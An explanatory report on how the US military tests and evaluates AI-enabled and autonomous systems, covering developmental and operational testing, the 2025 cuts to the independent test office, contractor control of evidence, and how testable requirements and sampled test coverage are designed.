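# Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Military Systems and Operator Understanding

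## How military systems are tested and what a test result tells the operator

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out what a weapon, vehicle, sensor or piece of software does, where it fails, and whether its crews can use it. Testing produces data, which evaluators compare with what the contract requires and what the mission needs. The work begins with laboratory trials of single components and often continues after a system has entered service. Officials use the results to decide whether to build and field the system, and operators need the same results to know when it will fail.

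Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) divides testing into developmental, operational and live-fire testing.

### Three kinds of testing

Contractors and government testers conduct developmental testing while engineers are still designing the system, to find faults and guide the engineering. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes the purpose of this testing as feedback on the design before initial production or deployment. In the Air Force, the testing centres on whether an aircraft is safe to fly, according to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the Department of the Air Force (DAF) by the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. It also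 covers integrating hardware with software and complying with the contract.

In operational testing, typical users operate the system. US law (as published by the legal database CounselStack) defines this testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". Each military department has its own operational test agency, which reports to the head of the service rather than to the programme buying the system. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction that binds the whole department, testers must use trained operators, equipment that represents what the factory will deliver, and the threats the system will face in service. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the advocacy group POGO, states that the law bars manufacturers from taking part. The instruction is a little looser, allowing a contractor's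 staff to do in the test whatever they will do for the system in real operations, such as maintaining it.

An operational test ends in two main judgements, effectiveness and suitability. Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Suitability is the degree to which the unit can keep the system in satisfactory use, and it includes reliability, safety, the human interface, manuals and training. Both are judgements of the equipment together with the people who use it, rather than of a rifle or radar alone.

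Different operational tests support different decisions. An early assessment, often a study of documents and developmental data, identifies risks for the programme manager. Initial operational testing supports the decision to begin full-rate production, and a major programme may not exceed a low production rate until the Secretary of Defense and Congress have the test report. Follow-on testing comes later, when engineers have modified the system or the enemy has changed. POGO points out that the Secretary can still order full production of a system with serious reported deficiencies, and did so with the F-35 fighter.

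In live-fire testing, government testers fire real munitions at a combat-loaded vehicle, ship or aircraft to learn whether it and its crew would survive. If the system being tested is a weapon, they fire it at realistic targets to learn whether it destroys them. Congress required this testing by law in 1986 after a dispute over the Bradley infantry vehicle. James Burton, an Air Force colonel, had struggled for years to get the Army to agree to fire anti-tank weapons at a Bradley carrying its normal fuel and ammunition. The tests start with components, while a vulnerable design is still cheap to change, and their results also inform the production decision. The current instruction extends the tests to cyberattack and electronic attack.

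The Air Force has traditionally done developmental testing first and operational testing second. Aircraft that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing, and those that passed went to squadrons. The National Academies judge that this sequence worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but does not work for AI, because developers must keep retraining and retesting AI systems as conditions change.

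### Why Congress created an independent office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, here called the operational test office) in September 1983. The office approves the services' test plans, observes the tests, analyses the data independently and reports to the Secretary and to Congress, but it does not run the tests itself. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office's capacity to do this work has shrunk since a reorganisation in 2025.

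POGO traces the office to the embarrassments of the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat with deadly results, and the Sergeant York, a radar-directed anti-aircraft gun. The gun is the better documented cause. Three months before the law passed, Conahan (1983) gave a Senate committee the congressional auditors' view in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*. He listed the Sergeant York among several programmes in which the Army had pressed ahead although tests had identified major problems, but he did not mention the rifle. He also reported that the Army's own test agency had found limitations in the gun, including a susceptibility to electronic noise, and that these were missing from the data sheet sent to Congress.

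### Verification, validation and assurance; automation, autonomy and AI

Verification, validation and assurance have different meanings in military testing. Verification means checking a system against its stated requirements. If the contract for an uncrewed undersea vehicle that hunts mines requires its sonar to detect a metal cylinder of a certain size at a certain distance, engineers verify the sonar by measuring whether it does so. Validation means checking that the system is right for its real use, for instance by sending the vehicle into a silted harbour full of scrap metal, where a sonar that meets the contract may still miss mines. (The Department of Defense also applies both terms to simulations, where verification compares a model with its developer's description and validation compares it with the real world.) Assurance is the justified confidence that a navy can draw from all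 this evidence before it lets the vehicle clear that harbour for a convoy. It always applies to a stated use, because good evidence about one harbour may be worth little in another.

In everyday use, automation means that a machine performs a fixed task, as when an autopilot holds a crewed patrol aircraft at a set altitude. An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without continuous human control. The mine-hunting vehicle is autonomous when it chooses its own search path and decides which objects to inspect again. The department defines autonomous weapons more narrowly, as those that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

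AI is one way to make a machine act autonomously. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers both software that follows complex rules written by programmers and learned components, whose behaviour comes from training data. An autonomous system can therefore work without learned components, and AI is also used in systems that are not autonomous. For example, Project Maven, a US programme that applies AI to surveillance imagery, helps analysts but does not move anything in the physical world.

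Testers can score an AI component alone, for example by the share of sonar images it labels correctly, but they have to judge an autonomous system by how it performs in its mission. Even an excellent classifier score doesn't show that the whole system can give a captain a safe channel.

### From the test range to the operator's mind

Under today's rules, a test finding like the Sergeant York's trouble with electronic noise is supposed to pass through many steps before it reaches the operator, roughly as follows.

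At the test event, testers record how the gun performed and the conditions, including the type and strength of the noise and which crew took part. If they lose or never gather required data, the test does not count as complete unless the operational test office waives the requirement. Analysts at the service's test agency and the operational test office then examine the data separately. The agency's report must include the test's conditions and limitations, the evaluation, and actionable recommendations.

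A Department of Defense instruction names the recipients of test reports. The agency's report goes to the head of the service, the programme manager and the operational test office. That office's own report goes to the Secretary's staff, the official who decides on production, the Joint Staff, the congressional defence committees, the military services and "other key stakeholders". Crews and the schools that train them are not named, though the wording is broad enough to include them, and user representatives sit on the team that plans the tests. The instruction does not explicitly assign anyone to turn findings into lessons for crews, so that work falls to the services' own instructors and doctrine writers. Outsiders have also lost their view of this stage. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported in August 2026 that the office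 had pulled all its public reports from its website.

If the finding gets through, instructors would show trainees what the display looks like when noise is degrading the radar. Commanders would change their tactics, perhaps by placing the guns differently or by telling crews when to stop relying on the radar. The last step is the gunner's mental model, the working idea of what the system does, why, and when it will fail. A gunner with a sound mental model would see a strange display and suspect the radar, while another gunner might think the display showed something real in the sky.

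Information about a system's limits can be lost at every stage between the test and the operator. For example, a manual may condense a page of test conditions into a paragraph, which operators then reduce to a habit. In the case of the Patriot missile system, a test finding was left out of the document meant to inform Congress. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 after test findings about the system had failed to reach their crews.

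According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, good testing characterises when a system performs effectively, when it is ineffective or unsafe, and when its performance is uncertain. Operators should learn all three, but the uncertainty is probably the easiest to lose before test results reach them. Instructors can retell the story of a failure on the range, while a condition that nobody tested is recorded only as a line under "limitations".

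The department also separates trustworthiness, a property of the system that testers can measure more or less objectively, from trust, which is personal and varies with experience, training and temperament. Tests provide direct evidence of trustworthiness, but they affect operators' trust only if the results reach them. Governments accept, at least on paper, that operators should get this information. Fifty-eight states, including the United Kingdom and Australia, have endorsed a 2023 declaration under which personnel who use military AI should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limitations.

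### Supervisory control and the person whom older tests relied on

A gunner who tracks an aircraft by hand continuously learns about the gun by sight and touch. In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated process and intervenes when necessary. The supervisor must judge from a display, sometimes late and from far away, whether the machine is about to go wrong, and so relies more on a mental model of the machine than the gunner does.

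The Department of Defense sorts human-machine arrangements by the human's role in the decision. A human "in the loop" approves or rejects the system's recommendations. A human "on the loop" watches and steps in for exceptions, which is the closest match to supervisory control. With the human "out of the loop", the system runs without oversight. One machine can move among all three. In the guidebook's example, a ground vehicle drives itself on open roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, and signals for a remote operator to steer it through. Testers then have to examine the vehicle with the human, without the human, and during each handover, including when the human fails to make an intervention that the design relies on.

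Conventional systems were easier to test because testers could assume that a trained person would handle whatever the test left out. The concept of operations, which describes how a force will use a system, left much unstated because people could infer it. Operators served as an independent layer of safety, with years of practice in avoiding accidents, and gave incoming information a "sanity check". They also adjusted the system to the weather, the terrain and the enemy, so evaluators could test a sample of conditions and rely on the operators' skill to cover many of the gaps between them.

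Operators sometimes went well beyond what the designers had planned. Engineers built the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb to hit static targets such as buildings, but aircrews worked out techniques for hitting moving vehicles with it. Nobody had to prove in advance that the bomb could take on this role, because the aircrews adapted how they used it. If a force wanted an autonomous weapon to make a comparable change of role, the department expects that testers would have to do most of the work of proving that it could.

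Testers used to assume that trained operators would keep a system safe. That was never fully reliable, and the guidebook acknowledges that accidents kill people in the US forces every year even with highly trained operators. But the assumption was a reasonable shortcut, and it fitted a definition of effectiveness that measures the unit together with its equipment. Autonomy removes the operator from continuous control and moves much of the responsibility for safety to the designer, the developer and the tester. Supervisory control is an awkward case in between. An operator is still present, so testers must account for human performance, but that operator may see too little, too late, for testers to rely on them to prevent an accident.

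### The September 2025 guidebook

The guidebook is the department's fullest attempt to tell testers what to do about this. The office that oversees developmental testing produced it mainly for independent government test teams, but also for industry, commanders and operators. It offers methods and best practices for the whole life of a system, from early simulation to checks after fielding. It is not a directive and assigns no responsibilities. The authors call it a snapshot and expect to revise it often.

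They describe two overarching challenges. The first is organisational. Software changes so often that testing has to become continuous, instead of happening in separate stages before each big decision. The second concerns the machine's decision cycle, which they describe using a military model called the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). A sensor error at the "observe" step can grow through the later steps, so the system may not work properly even when each component does.

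Testers face thirteen specific challenges. Five concern what they are trying to establish: requirements, safety, ethics, test coverage, and missions that change after the design is fixed. Three come from the technology: "black box" components whose reasoning nobody can inspect, systems that keep learning in service, and weaknesses that an enemy can exploit. Test organisations also lack suitable data, infrastructure and trained staff. The last two challenges are teamwork between humans and machines, and integration with other systems. Participants in a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems rated safety the most critical challenge.

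The list includes both old and new problems, as the paper partly acknowledges. The paper notes that problems with requirements are a familiar cause of project failure, and that inadequate coverage is "not unique to autonomous systems", only far harder to avoid in them. But continued learning in service has no close precedent in conventional weapons, because the system in use may no longer be the one that testers measured.

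The guidebook covers only military systems that use AI to make decisions and that act physically, on land, in water, in the air or in space. It excludes simple automatic systems, the automation of single tasks in human-operated equipment, and decision aids that do not physically act, such as a tool that labels vehicles in surveillance imagery. The department's companion guidebook for AI-enabled systems and its 2024 manual for their operational testing do offer some guidance on such tools. But physical action is an odd criterion from the operator's point of view. The National Academies warn that an AI model could mislabel an object absent from its training data, and that a targeting decision could then be based on that label. An analyst using such a model needs to know when its labels are likely to be wrong, just as the supervisor of an autonomous vehicle needs to know when the vehicle is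 likely to make a mistake.

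## Late testing, restricted data and reduced independent oversight

Testers who join a programme late can still find faults, but by then the contract has fixed which data the government may see, and the system may already be in production. GAO has listed US weapons buying as a high-risk government activity for 35 years, partly because programmes run late and deliver less than promised. The problem is much older than AI, but AI makes it harder to recover from starting tests late.

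### Testers arrive after the main decisions

In a December 2025 review, GAO compared the Department of Defense's test policies with the way leading companies develop products that combine hardware and software. It read seven policies, visited a main test organisation in each of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and examined the plans of eight weapon programmes. It excluded guidance because guidance is not mandatory, so a document like the department's guidebook on autonomous systems would have been outside its scope.

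They looked for four practices. Testers should help write the acquisition strategy, which sets out how a programme will run and what it will require of the contractor. They should test in repeated cycles, starting with the first version useful enough to field. They should have access to digital twins (virtual copies of a system that update as new data arrive) and digital threads (shared data sources that connect everyone working on it). Users should give feedback throughout, under a written agreement that specifies how.

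The department buys weapons by several routes. Its policies for software and urgent needs contained some of these practices, but its policies for major programmes and the "middle tier", a faster track for prototypes and quick fielding, mostly did not. Those last two routes take most of the money, and planned investment in 79 major programmes alone is about $2.3 trillion. Department-wide policy requires an iterative test strategy only for software programmes, although every programme must test its cybersecurity iteratively. The policy on developmental testing gives testers a role in the acquisition strategy for software and middle-tier programmes, but not for major ones. The newer policy on operational testing covers every route. Neither policy specifies whether testers may use the contractor's digital twin.

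The eight programmes did no better than the policy. Officials from nearly half of them told GAO that they had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy, and some programmes formed their test teams only after writing it. The strategy for the T-7A, an Air Force training jet, did not describe timely access to the contractor's test data or digital model. Test plans for new sensors on the F-22 fighter did not address how continuing feedback from users could shape the testing. The Army planned to use digital tools on its new assault aircraft, but not to test it iteratively, and the Navy only partly did so with its Ford-class carriers.

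Eight programmes cannot represent the whole department. But the auditors chose them partly because officials or documents had identified them as possible users of modern design tools or test methods, so their results should, if anything, have been better than those of the department as a whole.

The T-7A has since become an example of production starting before testing is finished. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the Air Force decided in April 2026 to begin production, although most developmental testing will not finish until April 2028 and some lower-priority work will last until May 2029. The auditors attribute the delay to extra engineering analysis, unfinished software, and too few flyable aircraft because of shortages of spare parts and maintenance staff. Better access for testers would not have fixed the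 parts shortage, but the Air Force might have learned more about the jet before committing to build it.

Programme managers have reasons to delay involving testers. Navy testers told GAO that the present system gives managers no incentive to approach them early, and that many managers put off testing while they deal with other problems. Officials at the Air Force's main test centre said that testers had historically not shared findings until the final report was signed, which left engineers less time to fix problems. GAO also traces many late surprises to the original business case, in which officials assume that a design will do well in tests. When it does badly, the delay is blamed on the test.

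The department accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one that would have made the Navy write user agreements into its test policy. The Navy replied that its programmes already consult fleet operators about which missions and conditions to test. GAO answered, reasonably, that asking operators what to test is different from hearing from them throughout the testing.

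Even the accepted recommendations have moved slowly, because several offices are waiting for one another. The department's test officials say they cannot require early involvement until the acquisition office changes its policy, and the Navy wants to wait for the department. Drafts exist, including one that would involve test teams in writing requirements and contracts. But the department and the services had not yet addressed any of the 13 recommendations, according to an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), a Democratic critic of the department's cuts to test oversight.

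The Defense Science Board, the department's independent scientific advisory committee, had already given this advice in two reports on testing in 2024. As GAO summarises them, the May report found that digital engineering can improve the cost, schedule and performance of complex projects, but that the department has no common standards for representing systems digitally and some programmes cannot afford the tools. The August report called for continuous development and testing, starting before a formal programme exists. It also recommended that new programmes include requirements for testability, automate as much testing as they can, and find ways to report data that engineers can use to improve the system, and that the department take a comprehensive approach to developing its test workforce. An official at the operational test office responded that the test community already knew about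 the issues in the August report.

Both bodies examined only the US department. British and Australian forces buy and test systems under their own rules, so the findings may not apply to them.

Involving testers late is a bigger problem for autonomous systems than for conventional ones. Testers who first see a conventional aircraft after it is built can still measure how fast it climbs. For an autonomous system, much of the useful evidence comes from development, such as which versions failed, what the engineers changed in response, and what data they used for training. Testers also need a record of what the system sensed and which options it considered before it acted, and engineers have to plan for that recording early in the design. The board's advice about testability therefore matters more for an autonomous vehicle than for a conventional truck. A policy built around a few large test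 events also does little to support the continuous testing that changing software requires.

### Contractors hold much of the evidence

Military testers often depend on evidence that others control. Air Force testers told GAO that they rely on acquisition officials to obtain the contractor's models and data through the contract, and that negotiations sometimes took an extra year. Army testers have to go through the programme manager. Testers also rely on programmes to pay for digital tools, so those working with a poorly funded programme may have none. This arrangement is awkward because a manager whose programme might do badly in a test has a good deal of influence over what the tester can see.

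The same problem is worse in AI purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 purchases in depth, four of them by the Department of Defense, and draws on interviews with officials at five agencies. Officials at all five had trouble establishing who owned the data and intellectual property, and deciding how to test and evaluate AI. Some of the more experienced officials said the government should prioritize owning the data over acquiring the algorithms.

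Project Maven, the imagery programme, had both problems. The department first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries because the contracts did not clearly specify them. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements for the models before they award follow-on contracts. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers, contracting staff and programme staff, and still wanted more training afterwards.

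In a civilian case from the same review, officials at the US disaster agency bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract to meet a deadline. This limited the terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to do further testing after the award. A military buyer in a hurry could easily do the same, leaving the operator with a tool that nobody was obliged to test again.

People in defence have long complained that vendors control the evidence. Missile makers guard their designs too, but the government can fire a missile at a target and measure the miss, and the next missile off the line should behave similarly. Agencies, however, often buy AI as a service, in which the vendor continually supplies the model's outputs. GAO notes that a model's reliability can decline over time, and that buyers face greater risk if they leave AI terms out of the contract. In July 2025 the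 department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, under an authority that bypasses the ordinary procurement rules. Such agreements attract firms that dislike those rules, but earlier audits found that they can reduce accountability and transparency.

### The cuts to the operational test office

An independent evaluator with enough staff can make up for some of this by asking questions a programme manager would rather avoid. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the operational test office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and to end its contractor support within seven days. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 posts had been filled.

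The office later regained some posts. It had 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and GAO counted the same number in January 2026. The cyber programme fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine, while land and expeditionary warfare fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five. The reorganisation also closed two directorates. One handled networked systems, space and missile defence, and the other covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which presumably included much of the office's thinking about AI.

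The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. The cuts do not explain all of this drop. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged, the department had cancelled others, and the office had decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even with fewer programmes to oversee, the number per authorised post rose from about two before the order to nearly four afterwards.

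Coverage is lowest among programmes on the fast-track acquisition route, known as the middle tier. As of February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Staffing is part of the reason, but the law also does not explicitly put these programmes under the office. GAO reported that the office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, feared that the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. The officers did not say that any service had done so.

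The reorganisation also cut off the office's access to raw test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, manages these data for the department under contract. When Hegseth's order stopped the contract work, action officers lost access just as they were taking over programmes from colleagues who had left. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they could work on classified programmes. GAO has asked whether the department needs its own data repository. That seems sensible whatever one thinks of the staff cuts, because an office that evaluates weapons should not lose its evidence when a support contract ends.

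The office also used to have deputy directors from the senior executive grade, roughly equivalent to two-star generals in their dealings with the services. Lower-grade staff now do those jobs on top of their own. The senior posts had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes, according to auditors' findings quoted by the Office of Senator Warren.

Action officers told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as a particular gap. GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The officers work in the office that lost the posts, so they have an interest in the finding, but the workload figures are consistent with their account.

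The auditors found a risk, but no confirmed case in which a weapon reached troops with a defect that the office had missed. That is only modestly reassuring, because they finished about a year after the order, weapons take many years to develop, and undocumented shortfalls are hard to find. The office that would normally find them has also lost staff.

Weaknesses that evaluators don't document are a particular problem for operators, who can often work around a weakness, but only if they know about it.

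Documentation that did exist has also become harder to get. By the end of July 2026, the operational test office had taken its annual reports offline. Before that, anyone, including an instructor, could look up its findings about a weapon without asking permission. POGO has archived copies of the annual reports and the oversight lists. The Office of Senator Warren argues that the removal defies the intent of Congress. It may be right about the intent, but the passage of law it quotes requires the director only to send Congress an unclassified version, not to publish one.

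Congress has mildly resisted the reorganisation. Its defence act for 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Congress separately demanded a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, and that report was overdue in May 2026. As of June, the office was analysing its workforce and workload.

A shortage of experts would hurt any test office, and AI makes the problem worse. Someone who evaluates a radar jammer with a learned component has to understand both electronic warfare and machine learning, and few people do. Officials in several military departments told GAO that they struggle to compete with private-sector pay for staff with digital skills. In the review of AI purchases, all five agencies reported too little access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. Overworked evaluators of conventional weapons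 can rely on decades of established methods, but the methods for AI are still unsettled, so testing it depends much more on the judgement of the evaluators who remain.

### The office for responsible AI

Besides the operational test office, the department has a Responsible AI Division whose tasks include assessment, testing and monitoring. The division is under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads AI policy. "Responsible AI" is the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found that the approach had problems with staffing and collaboration. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

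*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts that month. By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. The working council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

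Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that while the council was not meeting, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems they thought it could have helped with. Air Force officials developing their own rules, for example, had difficulty finding out what others were doing. The council has met again since, but in October 2026 it still had no charter defining who does what. The department agreed to both of the auditors' recommendations, to define the council's roles and meetings and to address the staffing.

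The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Ten answers are too few to generalise from, and the unsure respondents may not have been in charge of monitoring. Still, their uncertainty is not encouraging, because their offices are responsible for the systems.

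These findings are about policy staff and committees, and the division does not replace the services' test agencies, so a vacancy there does not mean that a particular drone went untested. Vacancies do make each service more likely to develop its own way of testing AI and to repeat another's mistakes. In GAO's review of AI purchases, the department conceded that it was not ready to share lessons from them because its policy did not require anyone to collect any.

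The division's task has also changed while much of the original plan remains unfinished. In August 2025 the department moved the AI officer, who had reported to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. This is a step down, but it could help because the same Under Secretary sets policy for developmental testing. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy that puts speed first and calls for an "AI first" force. As GAO describes it, responsible AI now includes using models whose makers place no limits on lawful military uses. That may or may not be a good rule for buying software, but it doesn't help testers determine when the software fails.

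### Acquisition risk and operational risk

The reforms address a real problem, though critics of the cuts can make them sound like simple carelessness. According to GAO, major programmes expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with ten for a similar group in 2019. Troops have to fight with older equipment in the meantime. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant, roughly, that the department should accept more failed or imperfect programmes if soldiers then get useful weapons before they need them.

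The memorandum that set out this overhaul directs the department to modernise its test infrastructure, make its test approach adaptable, streamline test requirements and reduce test oversight. Its emphasis on faster and more flexible development is close to what GAO has recommended for years, and GAO says it reflects several of its own practices. However, GAO has not recommended reducing independent oversight. It sent its draft report to the department months before the memorandum appeared, and did not assess how the memorandum's changes would work.

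Hegseth gave duplication and cost as his reasons for cutting the test office. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* quotes the promise to remove "redundancy in the defense acquisition system" and to save more than $300 million a year. These reasons have some merit. Each service already has an operational test agency, and the central office runs no tests of its own, so it can look like a second group reading the same data.

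But the second reading was much of the reason for creating the office. Another test agency inside the Army would not have kept the Sergeant York's limitations in the data sheet for Congress, since the Army's own testers had already found them, but an outside office with access to the data might have. Some of the office's work may well duplicate the services' own, but the department has not published an analysis showing which work does. Senator Warren's office is still asking for the studies behind the cuts and the savings estimate.

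The department's own response to the December 2025 review also weakens the claim about speed. The department and the Navy both objected that the auditors had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO then clarified that delays come from a combination of factors, including technical problems that programmes discover late. If testing is not what slows programmes down, cutting the number of people who oversee it will not speed them up much. The department could reply that less paperwork for the central office might still save some weeks or months, but this is a small saving compared with 12 years.

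*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said that the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence project, helped trigger the cuts. The official memorandum gives a different account, but the merits of the reorganisation don't depend on which is right.

Who bears the risk once the department has accepted it matters more. Hegseth's bargain works well when users can spot a fault quickly, survive it and get it fixed. Cheap uncrewed aircraft may often meet those conditions. If one crashes into a hillside, the unit loses a machine, but engineers gain data about real conditions that a test range could not have provided. In such cases, early fielding may teach operators more than another year of trials.

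Leaving conditions untested is much harder to justify for an autonomous system that can kill the wrong people, or whose errors look like normal operation on a supervisor's screen. The crew has less chance to notice a fault and take over, so an accident may be the first sign of it. An untested condition that the department records as an acquisition risk then becomes an operational risk for the supervisor, who may not know that anyone accepted it.

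## Requirements and test coverage for machines that make decisions

Testers cannot judge whether a machine made the right decision until someone has defined what the right decision is. For most equipment, setting requirements is manageable. An engineer can require a radio to reach 30 kilometres or a battery to last eight hours, and a tester can measure both. In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense calls requirements for hardware, power and communications tractable, but says those for autonomous behaviour often are not. They tend to be too broad or too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable.

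### Rewriting "avoid non-combatants"

If an army required an armed, uncrewed ground vehicle to "avoid non-combatants", testers could not tell whether any vehicle met the requirement. "Avoid" might mean not driving into people, not pointing a weapon at them, or not selecting them as targets. "Non-combatant" is a legal category that a camera cannot detect, and a person's legal protection can change in seconds, as when a soldier surrenders. The requirement also omits the conditions under which it applies and the acceptable failure rate. If it allows no failures under any conditions, no finite number of tests could confirm that a vehicle meets it.

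A testable version might read like this (the numbers are invented for illustration):

> By day or night, in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, with up to 40 people in view at 50 to 500 metres, the vehicle shall select an unarmed or surrendering person as a target in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. Testers shall demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence.

Testers now have conditions to reproduce, an event to count, a threshold and a standard of proof. They would still have to define an encounter, perhaps as one role-player coming into view and then leaving it. They would also need a requirement for selecting genuine targets, because a vehicle that never selected anyone would pass this one.

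The department's guidebook gives a simpler example of the same conflict, in which engineers want a robot arm to avoid objects while it grasps a tool. If they write that the arm "shall not contact objects", they also forbid it to pick up the tool. If they list the objects it must avoid, the list cannot include everything that might appear in the workspace. If they remove every detailed requirement as untestable and keep only a very general one, the designer has to guess what is required.

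The rewritten requirement also has a gap. A farmer who carries a rifle to protect his sheep is armed but still a civilian, and testers would not count selecting him as a failure. The vehicle could therefore pass verification against this wording and fail validation in a village where many people own guns. The threshold is also uncomfortable because it puts in writing how often a government will tolerate the machine choosing the wrong person. Commanders, lawyers and ministers have to set that number before testers can measure performance against it.

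### What the operator used to supply

A human driver following a convoy will brake for a child without being ordered to, but an autonomous vehicle needs this behavior written into its requirements. The right action often depends on the circumstances. Stopping for a person in the road is right in a market town but could be fatal in an ambush. A complete requirement would have to set out the actions available to the machine and the circumstances in which each is correct.

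*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally et al., 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends specifying autonomy task by task instead of for the machine as a whole. Clearing a minefield, for example, involves picking a path, identifying the mines, and disarming them. A force might let the machine pick the path and identify the mines but leave the decision to disarm them to a human. Testers would then know which of the machine's decisions to examine.

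They also distinguish between decisions about goals, about what the situation is, and about what to do next. Testers have plenty of experience with machines that only decide what to do next, such as an autopilot holding a set height and speed, but have more trouble with machines that interpret what they see or set their own intermediate goals. A high hit rate, for instance, doesn't show that a weapon was aiming at the right things.

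Someone must also specify what the machine does when its instructions conflict, a sensor fails or its battery runs low. The guidebook calls for responsibilities to be clearly divided among the autonomy software, the software that handles faults, and any runtime assurance (a monitor that switches to a simpler controller when the system nears a safety limit). For the armed vehicle, the army has to decide what happens when a forty-first person comes into view. The vehicle could stop selecting targets, alert its supervisor, or continue outside the conditions it was tested in.

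Requirements can also be too specific. People often describe how a human does a job without realising it, and a machine may have a better way. The department therefore recommends stating what the system must achieve and leaving out the method, unless the method matters in itself, as it may when allies or bystanders are nearby. But even careful authors cannot foresee every scenario, so some of the machine's behaviour will always fall outside the written requirements.

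### Why testers cannot try everything

With the requirements written, testers have to decide where in the operating envelope to test. The possible factors include light, rain, wind, slope, vegetation, crowds, wildlife, radio traffic, the enemy's actions and the number of friendly units nearby. Suppose the army settles on 20 factors and gives each one three levels, such as day, dusk and night for light. The number of combinations is then

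3^20 = 3,486,784,401

or about 3.5 billion. At one test a minute, day and night, trying each combination once would take about 6,600 years. Three levels per factor is also crude, since "day" includes both an overcast noon and a low sun shining straight into the camera. The department's own estimate for autonomous systems is billions to trillions of combinations.

Software engineers often measure the share of a program's code that runs during testing. This measure is of little use for a neural network, which does much the same arithmetic on every image, so a single image can run nearly all of its code. NIST's *Autonomous Systems Assurance*, a project page of the US standards agency, argues instead for measuring how well the tests cover the conditions a system may meet. For many AI components, according to NIST, this may be the only way to judge whether testing was adequate.

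### Choosing a few tests out of billions

Military testers have always had to sample, and their standard tool is design of experiments. They vary many factors at once in a planned pattern, so that they can separate the effect of each one afterwards. For example, they might assume that the range at which the vehicle detects a person, y, depends on 20 numerical factors, x1 to x20, according to

y = b0 + Σ bi·xi + Σ bii·xi² + Σ bij·xi·xj + error

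The formula has one constant, 20 straight-line effects, 20 curved effects and 190 interactions between pairs of factors, which makes 231 unknown coefficients. In principle, 231 well-chosen tests are enough to estimate them all, and some extra tests would measure the random error.

The enormous reduction from 3.5 billion comes entirely from the assumptions. The formula treats the response as a smooth curve and ignores any effect that appears only when three or more factors coincide. These assumptions are often reasonable for something like detection range, but much less so for a rare and sudden failure, which may hardly change the average.

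Combinatorial testing requires no assumption about the shape of the curve. Testers build a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of levels for any two factors (or any three, or more) appears at least once. The list can be short because a single test of 20 factors covers 190 pairs. Ten factors at three levels have 59,049 combinations, but *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 14 as the smallest number of tests that covers every pair.

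It takes at most 20 tests to do the same for 20 factors. Testers can match each of the first ten factors with a twin among the second ten and run the 14 tests with twins always at the same level. These tests miss only the pairs in which twins have different levels. There are six ways to choose two different levels in order, so six more tests cover the missing pairs, each with all of the first ten factors at one level and all of the second ten at another.

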